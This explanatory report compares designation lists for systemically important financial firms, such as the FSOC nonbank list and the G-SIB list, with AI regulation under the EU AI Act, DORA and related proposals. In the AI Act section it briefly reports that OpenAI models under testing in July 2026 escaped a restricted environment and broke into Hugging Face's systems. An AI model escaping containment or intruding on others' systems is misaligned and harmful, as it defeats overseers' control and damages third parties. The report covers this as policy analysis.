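The Dodd-Frank Act allows the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, to name nonbank companies whose distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises them under stricter standards. The council has named four companies, and all have left the list.

| Company | Named | Left | How it left |
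|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Sold most of its business |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, after years of shrinking |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital was the finance arm of the manufacturer General Electric. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business and then ask the council to remove the label. By the time the council agreed, GE Capital's assets had fallen by more than half, it relied less on short-term borrowing, and it no longer owned a US bank. General Electric had other motives besides the label, since it also wanted to concentrate on manufacturing. Still, this is the clearest case of a list working as regulators hope, because the company made itself less dangerous partly in order to leave.

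MetLife sued in January 2015 to overturn its designation. A year later it announced plans to separate much of its US retail business, citing the burden of regulation as one reason. Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down the designation on 30 March 2016, before the separation had taken place.

She found three faults in the council's reasoning. The council had issued its procedures in April 2012 (Federal Register, 2023), along with guidance in which it undertook to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife, it assumed distress and considered the consequences, without explaining the change. It also failed to estimate the losses that MetLife's collapse would cause other firms. And it refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, although that cost could itself weaken the company. On this last point, the judge relied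 on a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court faulted environmental regulators for ignoring costs.

The first fault concerns the likelihood of failure, which the Basel Committee deliberately leaves out of its score. The judge held the council to its own guidance, without rejecting the committee's approach in general. The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018 under a new administration.

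AIG and Prudential didn't sue, though Prudential contested its designation before the council in 2013 and lost. In October 2015 the investor Carl Icahn urged AIG to split into three companies to escape the label, but management preferred to sell smaller parts of the business. The council released both companies after the change of administration. AIG had shrunk considerably by then, but Prudential had grown since 2013, so its release owed more to the council's new view of the risk than to a change in Prudential's conduct.

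### How the council's rules changed

Under guidance adopted in 2019, the council would name a company only after trying and failing to deal with risky activities across a whole market. It would also weigh the costs and benefits of naming the company and estimate how likely it was to get into distress. In November 2023 the council, under the Biden administration, dropped these steps. CREFC's *FSOC Proposes Changes to Nonbank "Systemically Important" Designation* (2026), a notice from a trade body for commercial property finance, describes the 2023 version as making designation easier. The council still didn't use it to name anyone, and American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that no company has received the label for more than a decade.

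On 25 March 2026 the Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed replacing its 2023 guidance with guidance that again puts activities first (*Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to look first at practices across markets "rather than single out individual firms", as quoted by CREFC. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains that the proposal would restore the cost-benefit analysis and the estimate of likely distress, both in line with the MetLife ruling. In *Back to the Future* (2026), the law firm Debevoise expects a longer and narrower path to designation. The council took comments until 14 May.

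Rules for an activity don't name companies, so they can't create a naming effect. But they also don't single out the companies whose failure would do the most damage, so they give no particular company a reason to shrink the way GE Capital did. The frequent changes also weaken the list, because a company that dislikes the label can wait for a more sympathetic administration, and investors have little reason to treat the label as permanent.

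### What a fight against the label reveals

A company can benefit from an implicit guarantee and still have reason to fight the label, because its decision depends only on what the label adds. Suppose lenders' hopes of a rescue save an insurer 300 million dollars a year before it is named and 350 million afterwards, while the stricter rules cost it 120 million. The label saves the insurer an extra 50 million but costs it 120 million, so the insurer should fight it, even though the whole guarantee is worth far more than the rules cost. The companies' resistance therefore need not mean that the label cost them more than any guarantee was worth, which is the simplest reading of these cases but would fit poorly with the gain in insurers' share prices that Dewenter and Riddick attributed to a guarantee.

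MetLife's lawsuit suggests that its managers expected being named to bring less benefit than the new requirements would cost. MetLife could leave the list without shrinking and keep whatever guarantee its size had given it, so the lawsuit doesn't show that investors expected no rescue. GE Capital gave up more of any guarantee it had, because it sold the business that might have needed rescuing.

The balance may be different for banks. A large bank already has a strict supervisor and capital rules, so being listed adds to a familiar burden. The insurers faced a new supervisor, the Federal Reserve, which had long experience of banks but little of insurance. It had not yet written capital rules for them and never finished doing so. Banks also have more to gain from lenders' confidence, because they constantly renew short-term debt and a slightly lower interest rate saves them a lot. Life insurers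 get most of their money from policyholders, who pay premiums over many years and often face a penalty for withdrawing early.

Large banks also find it much harder to leave the list. They can't challenge the global list in court as MetLife challenged its US designation, and a change of government doesn't alter their scores. A bank with a score of 430, the bottom of JP Morgan Chase's current bucket, would have to shrink by about 70% to fall below the cut-off if other banks stayed the same size. If it stays on the list, that may show only that the business it would have to give up is worth more than the surcharge costs.

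## What governments did when named and unnamed banks failed

Eight bank failures between 2017 and 2023 show what governments did, while share prices, borrowing costs and lawsuits reflect what people expect them to do. Named banks did not consistently receive more help than unnamed ones, as they should have if being on a list predicted rescue. The comparison depends on whether "rescue" means saving a bank's depositors, bondholders or shareholders.

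### Credit Suisse and the plan Switzerland didn't use

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had been on the G-SIB list since 2011. FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial supervisor, blamed its decline on repeated scandals, management errors and a badly executed strategy. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes what followed. In early October 2022, clients withdrew up to 15 billion francs a day. The bank had 230 billion francs in cash and other liquid assets, and survived without help from the central bank. A second run began on 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California. That evening the Swiss authorities announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements, but by Sunday, 19 March, the bank was no longer viable.

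That day UBS, the country's largest bank, agreed to take it over. The central bank offered loans of up to 200 billion francs, and the government guaranteed half of them. The government also promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets, once UBS had borne the first 5 billion. In the end taxpayers paid nothing, because Credit Suisse repaid the guaranteed loans by the end of May and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August.

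Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, while holders of its riskiest bonds, called AT1 bonds, lost everything. The bonds had a face value of about 16 billion francs, though their market value had already fallen to about 5 billion. Shareholders normally lose everything before any bondholder does, but the terms of these bonds required a full write-off if the state supported the bank. Revill and Illien report that the write-off led to legal cases against FINMA. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful, and FINMA appealed.

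FINMA had another plan ready, under which Credit Suisse's shareholders would have lost everything and more than 50 billion francs of its loss-absorbing debt would have been converted into new shares for bondholders. The bank would have reopened on Monday with capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets. Foreign authorities had helped prepare the plan for months and were ready to support it. Swiss officials did not use it because they feared that imposing such large losses just after the US bank failures would spread panic, and they doubted that clients would trust Credit Suisse on its own. As a result, holders of most of the loss-absorbing debt lost nothing the first time a G-SIB failed under the new rules.

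The Financial Stability Board, which had an interest in defending the framework it designed, concluded that the framework was sound because it had given Switzerland a workable alternative. Creditors have little to fear from a plan that officials pass over even when it is ready, which is the time inconsistency problem again. However, the plan would also have needed public loans of up to 100 billion francs, so choosing it would not have avoided state support.

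Investors may not have expected this outcome. In July 2023, representatives of 13 large global investors told the Board that the market had expected Credit Suisse to go through resolution, with losses for its bondholders. If they were right, a dozen years on the list had not convinced the bank's lenders that the state would protect them. But memories of expectations are less reliable than prices from the time. Ioannou, Iliopoulos and Wójcik interviewed 22 bankers, officials and advisers in the spring of 2021 for *Too-big-to-fail banking in Europe. An enduring challenge*. None of those asked about a bailout of the largest banks ruled one out, and one banker at a G-SIB called resolution planning "nothing else than paperwork" until a bank fails.

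### Silicon Valley Bank and other unnamed banks

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was not a G-SIB, and the United States has no separate list of banks that matter mainly to its own economy. SVB served technology firms and their investors and had assets of about $209 billion. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed the bank that morning.

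The FDIC, the US deposit insurer, at first treated SVB's collapse as an ordinary bank failure. Customers would get their insured deposits immediately. They would get a partial payment on the rest within a week, plus a claim on whatever the FDIC recovered. Two days later, the government invoked the exception in Congress's 1991 law on bank closures and protected every deposit at SVB. It did the same for Signature Bank, which had assets of $110 billion and failed that Sunday.

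Regulators had seen other banks come under stress and feared that uninsured depositors would run from any bank that resembled SVB. The Financial Stability Board found that similarities in how banks did business and funded themselves influenced this decision more than the size of the two failed banks. A score like the one for G-SIBs would have missed much of this danger, because it measures a bank's own importance and not how many other banks have the same weakness.

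The government protected depositors but let shareholders and bondholders take losses. The FDIC estimated the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits at $15.8 billion, which the law required it to recover from other banks. The Federal Reserve also began lending to banks for up to a year against the face value of their securities. A bank could borrow $100 against a $100 bond with a market value of $85, so it didn't have to sell the bond at a loss as SVB had done. Ebner and Westhoff note that the US Treasury backed this program, so taxpayers carried some risk even though banks would pay for the failures.

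First Republic, a San Francisco bank with assets of about $230 billion, failed on 1 May. It was larger than SVB, but the government did not use the exception again. JPMorgan Chase took over all the deposits and nearly all the assets, in a deal that cost the FDIC an estimated $13 billion. The deal again protected depositors but not shareholders or unsecured creditors. It also enlarged JPMorgan, which now has the highest surcharge on the G-SIB list. The Board warns that regularly selling failed banks to large ones could make the too-big-to-fail problem worse.

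The Bank of England had considered SVB's UK subsidiary so unimportant that it planned to put it through ordinary insolvency if it failed. The subsidiary had assets of £11.6 billion and lost about 30% of its deposits in five or six hours on 10 March. The Bank of England announced the insolvency that day, but buyers came forward over the weekend. On Monday it sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1 and wrote off the junior debt, all of which was owed to the US parent company.

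Being off the list may even have made the US government more likely to protect depositors. SVB, Signature and First Republic did not have to issue loss-absorbing debt. Such debt would have given uninsured depositors less reason to run. The FDIC also had little information to plan with, because SVB had filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022 and Signature had not yet filed one.

### A named bank in Spain and two unnamed banks in Italy

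The outcomes of two European cases in June 2017 were the opposite of what a naming effect would predict. Banco Popular was one of Spain's largest banks, and the Bank of Spain had named it an O-SII. When withdrawals left it short of cash, the central bank made emergency loans, but these lasted only a few days. On 7 June the Single Resolution Board, the authority that handles large failing banks in the euro area, wiped out Popular's shareholders and the holders of about 2 billion euros of junior bonds. It then sold the bank to Santander for one euro. Depositors and senior bondholders lost nothing, and taxpayers contributed nothing. Santander raised about 7 billion euros from its own shareholders to absorb the purchase.

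Later that month, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca failed in northeastern Italy. Neither was an O-SII, and together they had less than half of Popular's assets. The Single Resolution Board decided that their failure would not seriously threaten financial stability, so it left them to Italian insolvency law. The Italian government thought the damage to the region would be serious, so it paid the bank Intesa Sanpaolo about 4.8 billion euros to take over their sound business and guaranteed up to 12 billion more. Shareholders and junior bondholders lost their money, although many small investors received compensation. Depositors and senior bondholders were safe.

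Popular, the named bank, went through resolution without taxpayers' money, while the two unnamed Italian banks received billions. One reason is that Santander was willing to take on Popular's losses, whereas Intesa would buy the Italian banks only if the state covered the cost.

### Who was protected

In this table, "public money" means taxpayers' money that a government spent or put at risk for the failed bank. It excludes ordinary central bank loans and the costs that deposit insurers recover from other banks.

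| Bank | On a list? | All depositors protected? | Other creditors protected? | Public money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Yes, G-SIB | Yes | All except AT1 bondholders | Guarantees, with no final loss |
| SVB and Signature, 2023 | No | Yes | No | No |
| First Republic, 2023 | No | Yes | No | No |
| SVB UK, 2023 | No | Yes | All except the parent company | No |
| Banco Popular, 2017 | Yes, O-SII | Yes | All except junior bondholders | No |
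| Two Veneto banks, 2017 | No | Yes | All except junior bondholders | About 4.8 billion euros, plus guarantees |

Depositors were safe in all eight cases, whether or not the bank had been named. Governments used public money for one of the two named banks and two of the six unnamed ones, so being named didn't determine whether they used it. Officials' decisions depended more on whether they could find a buyer and on the harm they feared to similar banks, world markets or a regional economy.

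The country where a bank failed explains what happened to senior bondholders better than the list does. European authorities spared them at both named banks and at the unnamed Veneto banks. US authorities did not spare them at the three US banks, none of which was on a list. Without the Veneto banks, the pattern would fit a naming effect. The treatment of senior bondholders matters because most of the evidence on borrowing costs concerns senior debt.

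There are too few cases to tell how much the label changes the odds of rescue. Only one G-SIB in the table, Credit Suisse, failed. If we start by treating every probability of state support for a failing G-SIB as equally likely, that one case puts the chance at about 67%, but any figure from 16% to 99% is still plausible. Even a precise figure would not separate the effect of the list from that of the bank's importance. The table also leaves out any named bank that avoided failure because of its extra capital.

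A bank can be rescued without being on the list, as SVB was when its depositors received full protection. Being on the list also does not protect every creditor, since holders of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds and Popular's junior bonds lost their money.

### Where depositors moved their money

In the week to 15 March 2023, when SVB failed, deposits fell by about $120 billion at smaller US banks and rose by almost $70 billion at the 25 largest, according to the Federal Reserve's first figures. This is consistent with depositors believing that the government would save the largest banks, but they may also have thought these banks were sounder or already had accounts there. SVB's customers, for instance, typically had accounts at other banks and could move their money at once.

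Even if depositors were looking for a guarantee, these figures can't show that they used the list to find one. Only eight US banks were G-SIBs, so most of the 25 were not. A better test would compare named and unnamed banks of similar size, but this is difficult because some smaller G-SIBs have very different businesses. For example, State Street is a G-SIB, while U.S. Bancorp, with more than twice its assets, is not. State Street mainly serves investment funds and other institutions, which may choose a bank for its services regardless of whether they expect it to be rescued.

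In Switzerland, clients withdrew their money from a bank that was on the list. If the label created a guarantee, it was too weak to stop the run. The withdrawals don't prove that clients expected no rescue, because even a client who thinks a rescue is likely has reason to leave if moving money is easy and a mistake would be expensive.

### What Switzerland has changed

The takeover left UBS larger and the only G-SIB in Switzerland, so no other Swiss bank would be big enough to buy it if it failed. The Swiss Parliament's *Lessons from the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) presents the findings of a parliamentary inquiry, which blamed years of mismanagement and accepted that the authorities had prevented a global crisis. But the inquiry criticized FINMA for relaxing Credit Suisse's capital requirements. Such leniency can become forbearance, where a regulator chooses not to enforce a rule because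 doing so would harm others too much. A bank that is too important to close is also hard to discipline, so it may benefit from its importance years before it needs a rescue.

The main reform concerns the capital that a Swiss parent bank must hold against its foreign subsidiaries. The Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) explains that the parent can finance around half of their value with debt, which contributed significantly to Credit Suisse's inability to recover without help. Suppose a parent values its subsidiaries at 50 billion francs and must back 45% of that with shareholders' capital. If their value falls by 10 billion, the parent loses 10 billion of capital, but its requirement falls by only 4.5 billion. Its capital relative to the requirement is then 5.5 billion lower, just when it may need to sell a subsidiary to survive. If the parent had to back the full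 value with capital, the requirement would also fall by 10 billion, and the parent could sell at a loss without reducing its capital relative to the requirement.

In April 2026 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, proposed full backing, which it estimated would add about $20 billion to the UBS parent's capital. Parliament has so far preferred a slightly weaker rule. The upper house voted 29 to 16 in September for 90% backing (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). In the example above, this would leave the parent 1 billion worse off instead of 5.5 billion. A lower-house committee agreed by 13 to 12 on 24 November (Bilanz, *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer*, 2026). The full lower house is due to consider the bill in December, and a referendum could follow. UBS estimates that the 90% rule would require about $16 billion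 of extra capital (Colliander, *Bakslag för UBS*, 2026).

The Swiss Federal Council also consulted on a second set of measures until 19 November 2026. These would let FINMA intervene earlier and impose fines, and would make senior managers' personal responsibility clearer. The most senior or highest-paid managers at systemically important banks could have to return bonuses. These banks would need better resolution plans and a minimum amount of assets ready to pledge to central banks for loans, because Credit Suisse ran short of cash while it still met its capital requirements.

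Another proposal could strengthen the guarantee. Swissinfo reports that the Swiss government adopted a plan to turn the state-backed loans it had improvised for Credit Suisse into a standing facility for systemically important banks. The facility would provide cash and would not be meant to cover losses, but it would make short-term lenders more likely to get their money out. It would also tie public support directly to the label, which the G-SIB list does not do. Lenders to a named Swiss bank could then rely on a law instead of inferring from the list alone that the state might help.

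## Lists of AI models and technology suppliers in law and in proposals

Governments have begun to single out technology companies and their products for special supervision, though no AI law offers developers anything like the loan facility that Switzerland plans for its banks. Governments worry about harm from the use of a product, such as an AI model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and about harm from an outage, such as the failure of a cloud service that runs payment systems for hundreds of banks.

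The score for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) measures only the damage a bank's failure would do, and that damage is also what tempts a government to rescue the bank. Whether an AI list could create an implicit guarantee therefore depends first on whether its entries were listed because of the damage their failure would do or because of another concern.

### Models with systemic risk in the EU AI Act

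The European Union's AI Act has a category for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The category covers the most capable of them. It applies to models rather than companies, so one developer can have several models in it.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts.

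Capabilities are hard to test, so the Act also uses a shortcut. It presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers that can have decimals. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take 29 days to reach the threshold. For language models, a common rule of thumb is

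$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24 and stays under it.

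A bank's G-SIB score is a share of a changing total, so the list stays at about thirty names however much banking grows. The AI threshold, by contrast, is a fixed number, so more models cross it as training runs get larger. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Developers plan their computing budgets well in advance and usually know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure* reproduces the rule that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

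When the European Commission designates a model by its own decision, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists these criteria, which include the training data, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and its number of business and end users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. In guidance from early 2025, the Commission wrote that a model may pose systemic risk because it is very capable or because it affects the market significantly for other reasons.

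The user numbers are the AI Act's closest measure of dependence. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, doubt that the annex widens the category much, because the category is still defined by reference to the most advanced models. They point out that systemic risk in finance means that one failure can set off others, whereas the Act is concerned mainly with the properties of a single model. It could therefore miss a small model embedded in critical infrastructure and cover a very large one that few organizations use.

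All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can request that a provider withdraw a model from the market. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

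These duties are meant to stop a model from doing damage. They include nothing like a capital surcharge, and they do not require the model's provider to set money aside for losses or to keep the service running through a bankruptcy.

### The list the EU has yet to publish

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no deadline. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list.

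In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission announced a list of more than 180 organizations that had signed a code on labeling AI-generated content, but no list of models. Still, the AI Office must have its own working list. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that on 24 August the Office sent formal questions to providers of general-purpose models, with additional ones for those whose models pose systemic risk. An analysis on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), says that the questions went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that the Commission did not publish all their names.

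A change in the law doesn't seem to have caused the delay. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned some uses of AI to make sexual images. Wilson Sonsini notes that it didn't change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models, and none of the amendments the Commission highlights concerns the list.

Outsiders can probably guess many of the entries on the list of models with systemic risk, as investors could with the first G-SIB list. The Commission publishes which companies have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has a separate chapter on safety for models with systemic risk. Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter in 2025, so outsiders would expect its models to be on the list.

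The list will depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. Signatories of an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) says that even the meaning of "frontier" depends partly on providers' own criteria. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

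The most capable models may also be missing, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested escaped a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was unclear whether the Act's duties applied, because OpenAI had not released the models.

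If the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the provider can request a reassessment after six months, but only for new and detailed reasons. After a refusal, it must wait another six months. For example, if the Commission designates a model in January 2027 and refuses a request in September, the provider can next apply in March 2028, by which time it may have replaced the model. Entries should therefore change much faster than on the G-SIB list, even if the providers stay the same.

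### Thresholds without names in the United States

US states have regulated advanced AI without drawing up lists. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its strictest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Any developer that meets the test must comply, even if no official has named it. According to an article in 虎嗅网, the California law also counts the computing power used for retraining, and an Illinois act on AI safety measures covers development as well as release. The main disclosure duties in both laws begin when a company deploys the model.

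Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None has become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block a model it considers dangerous. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An approval rule needs a definition of "advanced", but it does not need a public register of companies.

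### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The EU has already publicly named an AI service under another law, the Digital Services Act. The act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates each one by name, and by October 2026 it had designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine".

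The operator of such a service must assess and reduce four groups of risks: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. Uuk's October newsletter summarizes an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface. She considers this law the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, but notes that it does not govern how companies build or train the underlying models.

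The number of users could also indicate how many people an outage would affect, but the Digital Services Act doesn't use it that way. The four groups of risks in the Act concern what a service does while it is running. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, partly because it doesn't limit the concept to the most advanced technology.

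### Suppliers that banks can't easily replace

Financial regulators have drawn up lists that are much closer to the G-SIB list in purpose. On 18 November 2025, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets, named 19 critical technology suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities started from registers of financial firms' technology contracts. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data center operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

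Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the authorities applied the four criteria in Article 31 of DORA. The criteria are how badly a large-scale failure of the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. The customers' importance depends partly on how many of them are banks labelled systemic, so the bank lists help determine the technology list. None of the criteria concerns whether the supplier's products are dangerous or how likely it is to fail.

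Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but they are on the list because of the services they sell to financial firms. If banks came to rely on an AI model for critical work and could not easily switch, the same criteria could cover its developer without any new law.

The overseers can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes to its security or its use of subcontractors. They can penalize a supplier that refuses to cooperate with their inquiries, but suppliers don't have to follow their recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using a supplier. That threat is weakened by the fact that suppliers are listed because their customers would struggle without them. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers may remain limited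 even though some of the companies' EU subsidiaries are on the list.

DORA also allows a supplier that is not on the list to apply to join it. A supplier would have little reason to apply if designation were only a burden, as it apparently was for MetLife. It might hope that official oversight would reassure banks choosing between cloud services. This would be a naming effect, but it would come from customers' trust in supervision, whether or not anyone expected a rescue.

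In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the five additions announced in November 2026 brought the total to nine. Three regulators jointly oversee these suppliers. The regulators' rules, published in 2024, forbid designated suppliers from implying that the regulators approve or endorse them. The regulators evidently foresaw that customers might treat the list as a recommendation, and customers can still do so even if suppliers follow the rule.

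### Proposals that borrow from banking

*What if Facebook goes down?* (2020), by Carl Öhman and Nikita Aggarwal, applied the banking label to technology companies, proposing a special regime for "systemically important technological institutions". Like DORA, the paper deals with the loss of a service. It examines what would happen to users' data, and to communities that depend on Facebook to communicate, if the platform closed, and finds that existing law would deal with only part of the harm.

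*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes labelling some AI developers "systemically important AI institutions", a category explicitly modelled on the G-SIB list. The label would apply to laboratories whose capabilities, concentration of computing power or place in other companies' products "would make their failure or compromise systemically consequential to the AI ecosystem". "Failure" could cover a bankruptcy or a long outage, and "compromise" could cover the theft of a model. The paper describes the criterion only in words, without a score or a cut-off.

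The wider scheme covers the AI systems that laboratories use for their own research, testing and production, which are often more capable than the ones they sell. Mehta notes that the AI Act imposes some duties during development but largely leaves out tools that a company never intends to put on the market.

A model's safeguards would depend on three measures. One of them, called effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage the model could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

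$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R.$$

Here $C$ is the effective computing power used to train the model. $A$ measures the model's autonomy from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. $R$ measures its reach on the same scale, relative to the most widely deployed model. For example, a model trained with 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, has an ECAR of 4 × 10^25. If its developer keeps it in a sealed test environment, its reach falls almost to zero. Mehta would set a minimum value for reach so that nobody treats a sealed but very capable model as harmless. With a minimum of 0.05, the model's ECAR would be 4 × 10^24. The AI Act's threshold depends only on training, so it doesn't distinguish between the deployed model and the sealed one.

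Another measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to break the model, giving more weight to testers who are independent or have better access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, a thousand hours by a fully independent tester count as 1,000 if the tester can examine the model's internals, but as 200 if the tester can only use the ordinary interface. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, from 0 to 1.

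A high ECAR, little testing or a low safety score would lead to larger "buffers". These are controls that take the place of a bank's capital buffer, such as cutting the model off from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment or requiring more independent audits. A systemically important institution's requirements would also increase with its overall footprint, so it could not avoid them by spreading its work over many models.

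Mehta's counterpart to a bank's resolution plan is a plan for retiring a dangerous model or shutting it down in an emergency. Preparing one would help show who depends on the model. But a bank's resolution plan is meant to keep vital services running, while Mehta's is meant to interrupt a service safely, so it would help a government that wanted to turn a model off more than one that needed to keep a bankrupt developer's model available.

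The paper lists seven ways the scheme could fail. Companies might capture their regulator, or the government might abuse its power over them. High compliance costs might protect large laboratories from competition. Some countries might not take part, and strict rules might slow useful research or push it underground. Laboratories might race to pass milestones before the rules tighten, or manipulate the three measures. The paper does not list an implicit guarantee, although the Basel Committee's rules for G-SIBs begin with that problem.

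Mehta does discuss limits of the comparison with banking, which may explain the omission. Mehta argues that AI has no market in which counterparties constantly reprice a laboratory's risk, and no equivalent of a central bank that can step in after the safeguards fail. This is a good argument when the danger is a misaligned model that has already spread, because public money can't call it back. But a guarantee against a developer running out of cash is possible, because public money could pay its electricity bills and salaries.

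### Dangerous or indispensable

The table compares the lists and the proposed AI label. The last column shows when the harm that each one addresses would occur.

| List or label | What it names | Main test | Public names? | When the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI models | Advanced capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Required, but apparently not yet published | When the model works |
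| EU Digital Services Act | Online services | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yes | When the service works |
| DORA | Technology suppliers to finance | Disruption, customers, reliance, difficulty of replacement | Yes | When the supplier stops |
| UK critical third parties | Suppliers to finance | Threat to financial stability or confidence | Yes | When the supplier stops |
| Mehta's proposal | AI developers | Capabilities, computing power, use by others | Not specified | Either |

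The authorities may want to restrict a dangerous model or take it off the market, so an investor who learns that a model has been classified as dangerous has some reason to expect lower revenue. If a service is indispensable, however, the authorities will want to keep it running, and its lenders may reasonably hope for help in a crisis. A government can also name a developer to steer customers away from it, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

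Businesses build on the most capable models, so a model that crosses the AI Act's threshold may also have thousands of companies depending on it. If a regulator then found a serious flaw in the model, withdrawing it would remove the danger but also cause the disruption that a list like DORA's is meant to prevent. The AI Act's user counts indicate a model's importance to the market, but they do not show how many users could switch to another model in an afternoon and how many would need a year.

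## Whether investors and governments already expect AI developers to be rescued

A list can create an implicit guarantee only to the extent that lenders don't already assume one. European lenders seem to expect help for banks that are large in their home economy, whether or not those banks are G-SIBs, so the G-SIB list probably adds little to that expectation. Lenders to AI developers have no equivalent of the 2008 bank rescues to learn from. They have to base their expectations on what companies and politicians say, and both have said a lot about possible rescues since late 2025.

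### The dispute over a "backstop"

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance chips for data centers. The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she answered, "Exactly." Senator Elizabeth Warren later quoted the exchange in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Warren, 2026).

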